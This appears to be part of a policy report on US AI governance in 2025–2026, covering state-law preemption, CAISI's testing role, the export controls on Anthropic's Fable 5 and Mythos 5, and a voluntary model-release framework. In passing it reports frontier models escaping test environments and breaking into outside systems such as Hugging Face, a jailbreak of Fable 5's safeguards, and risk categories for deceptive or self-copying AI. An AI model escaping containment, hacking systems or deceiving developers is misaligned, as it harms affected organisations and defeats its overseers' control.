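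Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement describing the company's work with the government and arguing for policy over politics. He also supported a national standard, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025).

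Sacks and the critics of industry both use the word "capture", but they disagree about which rules companies want. Critics such as the AI Now Institute think companies get weak rules or none, so these critics want stricter ones. Sacks thinks a leading company seeks strict rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, so he wants fewer rules. His version is closer to George Stigler's original theory. Both accounts could be true of different companies, or even of one company on different bills.

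To support his claim, Sacks would need to show that Anthropic's proposals hurt smaller rivals and that this was their purpose. The public evidence is mostly against the first part. Amodei replied in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, 2026). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training costs. These rules could still burden a large rival, or a start-up that grows past the threshold. Sacks's claim about the states is weaker still, because the states' AI bills in 2025 covered subjects ranging from deepfakes to hiring, and one company can't have been behind most of them.

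According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), critics accused Anthropic of trying to protect its closed models from competition after it declined to join Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others in a letter defending open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026 Amodei denied ever having advocated a ban on such models. Later that year, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together. The administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An agreement among leading companies to slow down could reduce both catastrophic risk and competition, so the request alone does not show their motive.

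### The moratorium of 2025

The main policy to come out of this view was preemption of state AI laws. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws into the budget bill. The ban would have suspended laws against biased hiring software along with any laws on frontier models. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal broadband money so that it could stay in the bill.

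Forty attorneys general from both parties objected that the ban would leave consumers unprotected. In late June, 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas asked Congress to drop it to preserve their power to protect residents. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, worried about children online and about Tennessee's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it and helped lead the effort to remove the ban.

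On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* gives child safety and states' rights as the main objections. The margin exaggerates the opposition somewhat, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove the ban once it was clearly going to lose. But Republicans controlled both chambers and still could not pass it. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defense bill that autumn also failed.

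### The December order and the March framework

Trump then turned to executive power. His order of 11 December 2025 used several indirect methods:

- The attorney general would create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.
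- The FTC would explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make models alter truthful output.
- White House advisers would draft a federal law to preempt conflicting state laws, but would leave state child-safety laws alone.

The exception for children addressed one of the main objections to the moratorium, but not the one about states' rights. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who wanted his state to pass its own AI protections, had argued a few days earlier that an executive order could not preempt a state legislature. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, called the order "exactly the opposite of what our country needs right now", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In February 2026 the White House also objected to a transparency bill from Doug Fiefia, a Republican in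 Utah's House.

In its legislative framework, published on 20 March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". States would no longer regulate AI development or punish developers for crimes other people committed with their models, but they could still enforce general laws, including those on fraud and child protection. The White House also advised Congress against creating a new AI regulator. EPIC objected that the framework was "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

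Congress did not enact the framework. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reports that in June the White House was offering to support a child online safety law in exchange for preempting some state AI laws, but the two sides had not agreed on a text. The Great American AI Act, released that month, contained a narrower preemption clause. Supporters of preemption had gradually made more concessions on child safety, where Republicans found it hard to oppose parents and state officials.

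### The task force in court

The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force can't displace a state law by itself. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department first has to refer the law, then the Justice Department has to sue, and a court has to block it.

The Justice Department first targeted Colorado's act, the only state law Trump's order had singled out, by joining xAI's lawsuit against it on 24 April 2026. The order had suggested arguing that some state laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California pork law that mostly affected pork from other states. In Colorado the department relied on equal protection instead. It claimed that companies could avoid unequal results only by considering race, sex and religion, which would itself be discrimination.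 Sacks similarly wrote on X that AI models should not have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

No judge has ruled on that argument. The parties jointly asked for a pause because the legislature might change the law, and a magistrate judge granted it on 27 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. Colorado replaced the act in May. On 1 July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The FTC still had the replaced act in mind, as Sequeira noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

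The next dispute concerned a much more popular law, Minnesota's ban on websites and apps letting people use AI to "nudify" images. Penalties run up to $500,000, and a platform can be liable even if it did not know what a user was doing. xAI sued in July, arguing that the ban violated free speech. In August the Justice Department filed a statement in the case. It took no position on whether the judge should block the law, but argued that the ban went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry, as Constantin reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026).

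On 4 September, the judge refused to block the law, and xAI appealed. He found that the company had waited too long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, but did not decide whether the ban was constitutional, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has also failed so far to block California's training-data law, although its appeal is pending, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

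By late November 2026, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a ruling that a state AI law was invalid. The threat of a lawsuit may still discourage state legislators, but six months after Trump's order they were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI development immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). Many state officials want federal rules too, if they come with real duties, so it is hard to describe the conflict as one between states that want rules and companies that want a national market.

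### How far existing law reaches

Much of the case for waiting depends on old laws covering new harms. They cover some much better than others.

| Harm | What existing law offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that a product is safe | Federal and state laws on unfair and deceptive practices | Dangerous models whose developers made no misleading claims, unless the practice counts as unfair |
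| Biased hiring or lending | Civil-rights and lending laws | Any general duty to test software before using it |
| Sexual deepfakes | A federal duty on platforms to remove images after a complaint | A federal ban on tools that make them |
| A model that escapes during testing | Hacking and negligence claims once it has hurt someone | A federal duty to prevent the escape |
| Mass casualties | Lawsuits by survivors and the state | Full compensation, and any way to undo the deaths |

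Lawsuits over deception may be the best evidence for the light-touch view, because states can bring them without an AI statute. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their existing consumer laws. They accused it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing safety tests, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*.

Civil-rights law also covers software, but it has little effect unless somebody enforces it. The Trump administration scaled back disparate-impact enforcement and then attacked Colorado's attempt to require the prevention of discrimination. A scholar can consistently prefer old civil-rights laws to new AI laws, but an administration that is reducing enforcement of existing law will find it harder to argue that this law is enough.

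Lyons believes that litigation gives companies a reason to be careful and gradually shows which designs cause injury. This often works for ordinary products, but it fails for catastrophes, partly because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a model causes $5 trillion in damage and its developer is worth $965 billion, which was Anthropic's valuation in May 2026, as Kahn reports. Even if the developer could sell itself at that price and paid out everything, it would cover about 19 cents of each dollar of damage. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore give it much less reason to prevent the disaster than the public has. Courts also learn from repeated cases, and a society may not withstand many disasters of that size.

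Self-policing has a mixed record so far. Anthropic restricted Mythos before anyone was hurt. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused parts of its training for two weeks, but only after its models had broken into Hugging Face.

### The split over testing in 2026

Until 2026, most supporters of light regulation could also support the White House. That changed in early May, when news broke that the administration was considering government review of models before release. Lyons opposed the idea and saw no need for a mandate after Anthropic's handling of Mythos.

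Others accepted testing if it stayed voluntary. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), published by the James Madison Institute in Florida, endorsed a proposal for companies to give CAISI access to models with new capabilities a few weeks before release. Loesel mainly feared that officials would abuse a power to refuse approval. China began in 2022 by asking platforms to register their algorithms, and later withheld approval until it was satisfied with a model's ideology. An American administration might likewise start by asking for safeguards against cyberattacks and later ask why a model disagreed with federal policy.

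Trump's June order called the testing voluntary, but after the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic that month, OpenAI also limited a model at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime and said that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a license. A company can plan around a strict published rule more easily than around an official's unstated preferences, so opponents of licensing might reasonably prefer a narrow statute to official discretion.

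By August Sacks was a former official, but he still argued that a "DMV for AI", named after the state offices that license drivers, would leave models waiting in long queues and help China. Kahn replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, though he conceded that chains probably find it easier to comply.

After the November elections, Londono (2026) still expected Trump to favor light regulation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono argued that the threat of a veto gave Congress a chance to pass a modest federal law instead of a heavy one.

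## The view that national security sets the priorities

In June 2026 an administration that had opposed AI regulation since taking office forced an American company to withdraw its two newest models. This dismayed supporters of light regulation, but people who think national security sets the priorities could see it as part of a pattern. They argue that the federal government acts quickly on a danger when officials can describe it as a security threat and a security agency already has some legal power over it. Cyberattacks and help with making biological weapons meet both conditions, while biased hiring software meets neither. Loss of control is harder to classify because the threat comes from an American company's own product and may not involve a foreign enemy.

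The general idea comes from international relations. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde used the term "securitization" for what happens when a leader presents a problem as a threat to survival and the audience accepts this. The leader can then take steps that ordinary politics would not allow. The problem doesn't have to be the biggest one the country faces.

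American law gives officials practical reasons to present AI policy as a security matter. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts military and foreign affairs functions from public notice and comment. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from notice and comment and from the usual court review of agency action. Officials can classify their evidence, and judges tend to defer to the president on national security. Congress also moves faster on these issues, and has put many of its AI provisions into annual defense bills.

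### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, began with a much wider purpose. Vice President Harris announced it as the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. The department placed it inside NIST and asked it to help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to support research on new risks and known harms. Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser in Biden's White House, became its director in February 2024. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher known for his work on loss of control, became head of AI safety that April.

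The US AI Safety Institute at NIST was small. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, whereas Britain had started its counterpart with £100 million, and it had at most a few dozen employees in its first two years. No statute created it or gave it a right to see any model. It got access through agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, which let NIST examine their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

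The turn toward security started under Biden. In October 2024 he signed a national security memorandum that directed the US AI Safety Institute to test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for "system autonomy", which is close to loss of control. A month later the institute formed a task force with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments.

Trump's officials kept the security work and dropped much of the rest. Kelly left in February 2025, the month Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In March, *Wired* reported that NIST had deleted "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's outside partners and had added a request to reduce "ideological bias". On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation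 (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but national security made up most of the new remit. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models. That September it reported that China's DeepSeek models were less capable and less secure than American ones.

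Bias in the civil-rights sense was no longer on the agenda, and loss of control no longer had its own entry. This fits the security view well. But the name change did not bring a large new budget or any power over companies. In spring 2026, more of the leading laboratories agreed to the voluntary testing that Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted in 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. Several bills would give CAISI statutory powers, but none had passed by early December.

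### Mythos and the order of 2 June

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 worried officials because the model could find unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was concerned about the financial sector. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was receptive to his concerns and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. The government used no legal powers at this stage, and Anthropic itself decided who could have the model.

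The White House then drafted an executive order with a 90-day review period. Trump postponed it in May, saying it might stifle innovation. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, reportedly helped persuade him to wait and dropped his opposition once the period was down to 30 days. So the security officials got their order, but people who wanted light regulation got the review shortened.

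Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text in the Federal Register divides the work as follows:

- The National Security Agency, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and design the voluntary framework. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
- The Treasury leads a clearinghouse, later called GOLD EAGLE, in which companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.
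- CISA issues binding directives to protect civilian federal systems. It also helps organizations such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.
- The Commerce Department has only a consultative role, through the director of NIST. The order does not name CAISI, although CAISI had been testing frontier models since 2024.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is "covered". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early. Heath points out that this period ends when the trusted partners get the model, not at public release, as many news reports said. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves or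 specify when everyone else can use it.

Trump wrote this scheme specifically for AI, but it creates no power over AI companies and rules out mandatory licensing. Heath also notes that the order cites no particular statute. The part with the clearest legal force has little to do with frontier models themselves. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under criminal statutes that predate AI.

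Some people who favor stronger rules still saw promise in the order. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls it the "scaffolding" for a workable mandatory system, since regulators would first need a government test that can detect when a model becomes dangerous. This reasonably answers the objection that officials can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one. But a classified threshold is hard for outsiders to check or for a smaller developer to plan around.

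The agencies may also struggle to do the work. The Brennan Center reports that the administration had cut the staff of CISA, the main civilian cyber agency, by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order depends on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The cuts to CISA would be odd if national security simply set the government's priorities.

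### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak), and the government learned of this. An official quoted by Axios said the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

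At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national could use either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Transformer, an AI news site, argues in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that officials wanted this result all along and knew that an order about foreigners would produce it.

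The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers the letter cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a license when an export might end up with the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

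Congress had technologies like AI in mind in 2018. Later that year, when the bureau first asked the public which emerging technologies to control, its list included AI. But Congress wanted to keep technology away from foreign rivals, and controls usually applied to shipments of goods or transfers of know-how. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented. Earlier "is informed" letters had restricted sales to particular customers, and none had cut off all foreigners from an American online service.

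Lawyers found at least three weak points in the letter:

- **Which countries it covered.** The military-intelligence regulation concerns a short list of countries. The letter applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Chinese intelligence officer.
- **Whether using a model is an export.** The bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. It also wrote in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology does not count as a "release" of it.
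- **Whether the model is controlled technology.** The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not identify any such item.

On the second point, Commerce could argue that access might eventually give away the technology itself, because a foreign company can put millions of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would work. Engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States expressly excludes finished programs.

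A court might have settled these questions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing that it exceeded the statute. A week later Commerce lifted the controls, which removed most of what the company was challenging.

The factual case for the letter is also open to dispute. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow and said the company had received only verbal evidence of it. Anthropic later tested Amazon's findings, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models. If these results are right, removing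 Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers.

Anthropic has an interest in this account, but the government has not published a competing one. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review and said the law did not require it to, according to the financial data company S&P Global (2026). By then, CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered them extraordinarily strong.

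On 26 June, Commerce allowed approved American organizations to use Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for federal tests. Ten days after Trump introduced voluntary cooperation, the government had used a compulsory power, and by the end of the dispute Anthropic was offering much of the cooperation his order had asked for.

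### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called the change "bad news" and attributed it to a government request, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

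Officials used no formal legal power over GPT-5.6, but they had just shown what they could do to a company that refused. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes OpenAI as acting under pressure. In his July testimony, Kessler was asked how the government could get the next laboratory to come forward. He replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

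The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its main complaint, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), was that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, with no law authorizing it to do so.

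On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, but it had to provide an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government offered as its answer to the request for the framework's legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. Officials had drawn up the partner lists from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House cyber office.

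Those messages are dated from 25 June to 17 September. The system was already operating the day before OpenAI's limited launch, and more than a month before the framework was finished. It was still operating in September, so it was more than an emergency measure for a few weeks in June.

Parts of such a document may be worth keeping secret, because an attacker could learn from the exact test the NSA uses and customer lists are commercially sensitive. It is harder to see why the public can't know how long a review lasts, whether a company can appeal, or which law applies. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters because Britain's AI institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

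### The accord of 29 September

By September the administration faced a different problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models reached outside their test environments. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

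1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
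4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

Large banks manage financial risk this way, with each layer checking the one before it. The approach would have been useful at OpenAI. According to a *New York Times* investigation published the same day, executives there had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

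Legally, though, the accord is a statement of intentions. Neither Congress nor any agency made it binding. It sets no penalty, and nobody is responsible for checking whether a company has appointed an auditor or for publishing the auditor's findings. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". According to the accord itself, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

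The accord might still matter in court indirectly. If a signatory advertised its compliance but ignored the commitments, the FTC could pursue it for deception.

The accord is the only one of these federal measures that deals directly with alignment, and it is the weakest of them. This is roughly what the security view predicts for loss of control, because no security agency already has power over a company's experiments on its own computers.

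### The earlier dispute over military use

Any judgment of the government's motives in June has to take account of its dispute with Anthropic in February. Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted these limits removed and, when Anthropic refused, designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage or spying. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center, but the administration was still fighting over it that summer. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified work during the dispute.

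When Commerce acted against Anthropic four months later, many people suspected revenge. The suspicion is reasonable because the government had already punished the company once and gave no details of the threat, and in Anthropic's tests rival models could do the same things.

Other facts suggest that the military dispute did not drive the decision. The warning came from Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and had little to gain from hurting it. The officials most involved were Lutnick and Bessent, not Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who openly dislikes the company. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, and the administration also held back a model from OpenAI, with which it was on good terms. Allies of the administration have denied that the dispute played a part. The public record cannot settle this, but the treatment of OpenAI suggests that officials were worried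 about hacking in general. The dispute may still have affected how they treated Anthropic, which got a legal order with 90 minutes' notice, while OpenAI got a request.

### Improvisation, licensing or leverage

Observers read these events in three ways. Some see a necessary improvisation. Officials believed a dangerous product was on the market, no statute allowed them to recall it, and export law was the quickest substitute. Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank and harsh critic, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set by Congress.

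The national security view explains what officials did on 12 June better than what they did in the following months. An official who has to act on a Friday evening uses whatever law is available. By October the same officials had had four months to publish a procedure or ask Congress for a proper power, and were defending the secrecy of a seven-page document in court. In March the White House had also advised Congress against creating a new AI regulator, so the administration was partly responsible for the lack of better tools.

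Others call the system licensing without a law. Under ordinary licensing, a company needs an official's permission and faces consequences if it goes ahead without it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI waited 12 days for what the press described as a green light, and Kessler had explained what might happen to a company that did not cooperate. These events amount to licensing in effect, regardless of the order's wording. It is less certain how far the description still applies, because nobody outside the system knows whether a developer has since released a covered model without the government's agreement.

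Heath argues that the real purpose is leverage. He describes a "chokepoint state" that governs by controlling access to important goods, money or information, so that it can reward its allies and punish its opponents. Large AI companies that are confident of their access to the White House may be comfortable with this, since they help design the framework and can become gatekeepers themselves. The Center for American Progress offers a hypothetical example in which officials secretly give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. No evidence has emerged that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out because the framework is unpublished and has no known appeal process.

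These readings are partly compatible, because an official can improvise in good faith and still leave a successor with a means of coercion. The evidence is strongest that the system worked as licensing in practice, at least from June to September. It also supports the view that the system began as improvisation. Leverage is so far mainly a serious risk, and the supply-chain designation is the best reason to worry about it.

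National security also only partly sets the broader priorities. The Commerce Department has clear power over chip exports, and both parties describe China as a threat. Yet in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. S&P Global, citing figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that the export bureau had added no company to its blacklist between October 2025 and July 2026, the longest gap since 2008. Officials often put large commercial interests ahead of security concerns when the two conflicted. Security law does seem to determine what the government can do quickly about AI, but whether officials use it depends on other factors, including who is asking them to.

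### Which catastrophic risks the measures cover

Cyberattacks dominate all the binding and semi-binding measures of 2026. The other catastrophic risks appear mainly in the accord.

| Danger | Order of 2 June | June export controls | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks with a model's help | Hacking ability decides which models are covered | The reported reason for the letter | Included, without legal force |
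| Biological or chemical weapons | Not part of the test | Not part of the reported reason | Included, without legal force |
| Loss of control | Not part of the test, unless the model is also a strong hacker | No power over an escape inside the United States | Includes monitoring of alignment and unintended hacking, without legal force |

The gap on biology is a problem for the security view, which predicts that policy on biological misuse should advance alongside policy on cyber misuse. A model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI tests for biological dangers, but only with the companies' consent. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop an attacker whom a model had already helped. In May 2025 Trump ordered a new screening policy within 90 days, but the administration missed the deadline.

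One likely reason for the difference is that Mythos gave officials a demonstration. Banks could see that their own systems were vulnerable that month, and they had a sympathetic Treasury secretary. No comparable industry expects to be the first victim of an engineered virus. If this is right, identifiable victims have an advantage over uncertain ones in national security policy, as they usually do elsewhere.

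Loss of control got more attention after July, but largely because the escaped models had broken into other companies' computers. A model that deceived its developers without hacking anyone would attract much less interest from the NSA. The framework also concerns models that a company is about to give to outsiders, whereas the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing at OpenAI, so a 30-day review before release would have come too late.

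Models that anyone can download are a separate problem. Protect Democracy describes the framework as covering models whose developers do not release their code. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls also cannot do much once a model's weights are public, because nobody can then contain their distribution. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that Anthropic found could reproduce Fable's results, comes from a Chinese company, and the Commerce Department could not have withdrawn it by sending a letter.

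## What US AI documents cover, and whether one risk crowds out another

Researchers can test the first two views by counting how often AI documents cover each risk. If American institutions favor near-term harms, federal AI documents should cover discrimination far more often than catastrophe. If fear of catastrophe has pushed present harms aside, attention to discrimination should have fallen as attention to catastrophe grew.

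### Twenty-four risks in 684 federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) measures how federal documents treat 24 AI risks. It covers 684 documents from AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI-specific laws, bills, orders and standards. These are the documents from federal authorities whose last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

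Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already scored each document on every risk for a mapping project at MIT. A document scored 1 if it did not mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 if it set out explicit measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more.

Hung and colleagues turn these scores into two percentages. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk, with a score of either 2 or 3. Depth is the share of those mentions that score a 3. For example, 87 documents mention unfair discrimination and 37 of them contain detailed measures against it:

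- breadth = 87 / 684 = 12.7%
- depth = 37 / 87 = 42.5%

Ten of the 24 risks compare as follows.

| Risk | Documents mentioning it | With detailed measures | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 48.5% | 22.0% |
| Unreliable performance | 261 | 71 | 38.2% | 27.2% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 26.9% | 26.1% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 62 | 23.4% | 38.8% |
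| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 18.0% | 32.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 | 16.4% | 42.9% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | 12.7% | 42.5% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 32 | 12.3% | 38.1% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 5.6% | 26.3% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 | 5.3% | 19.4% |

Some advocates expected many rules about bias and almost none about catastrophe. That expectation, like the institutional view, fits how the documents cover loss of control but not how they cover misuse. The closest category to loss of control is AI pursuing its own goals, and only ten documents in six years contained detailed measures on it, compared with 37 on discrimination. Cyberattacks and weapons, however, get more mentions than discrimination and more detailed treatment.

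These categories don't match the usual terms exactly. "Dangerous capabilities" includes a model's ability to deceive people or copy itself as well as its ability to help with weapons. The weapons category also covers ordinary malware, so some of its 112 documents probably have little to do with mass casualties. One document can count toward several rows, so the rows don't add up to a total for "catastrophic risk".

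The paper's appendix also has an apparent mistake, with the definitions of fraud and of cyberattacks and weapons placed under each other's headings. If the counts are swapped too, cyberattacks and weapons would have 160 mentions and 62 detailed treatments. Either way, they rank ahead of discrimination.

Coverage of near-term harms is uneven. Toxic content, environmental harm and AI pursuing its own goals each appear in 38 documents, but 17 documents have detailed measures on toxic content, ten on AI pursuing its own goals and only two on environmental harm. Hung and colleagues observe that coverage is better for risks that fit an established area of regulation, such as privacy. It is thinner where a harm is indirect, builds up slowly or has no obvious culprit. This is close to the mechanism that Kolt and others proposed, but it applies to job losses and carbon emissions as much as to AI that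 escapes human control. Coverage may depend on whether an agency already knows how to handle a harm rather than on when the harm arrives.

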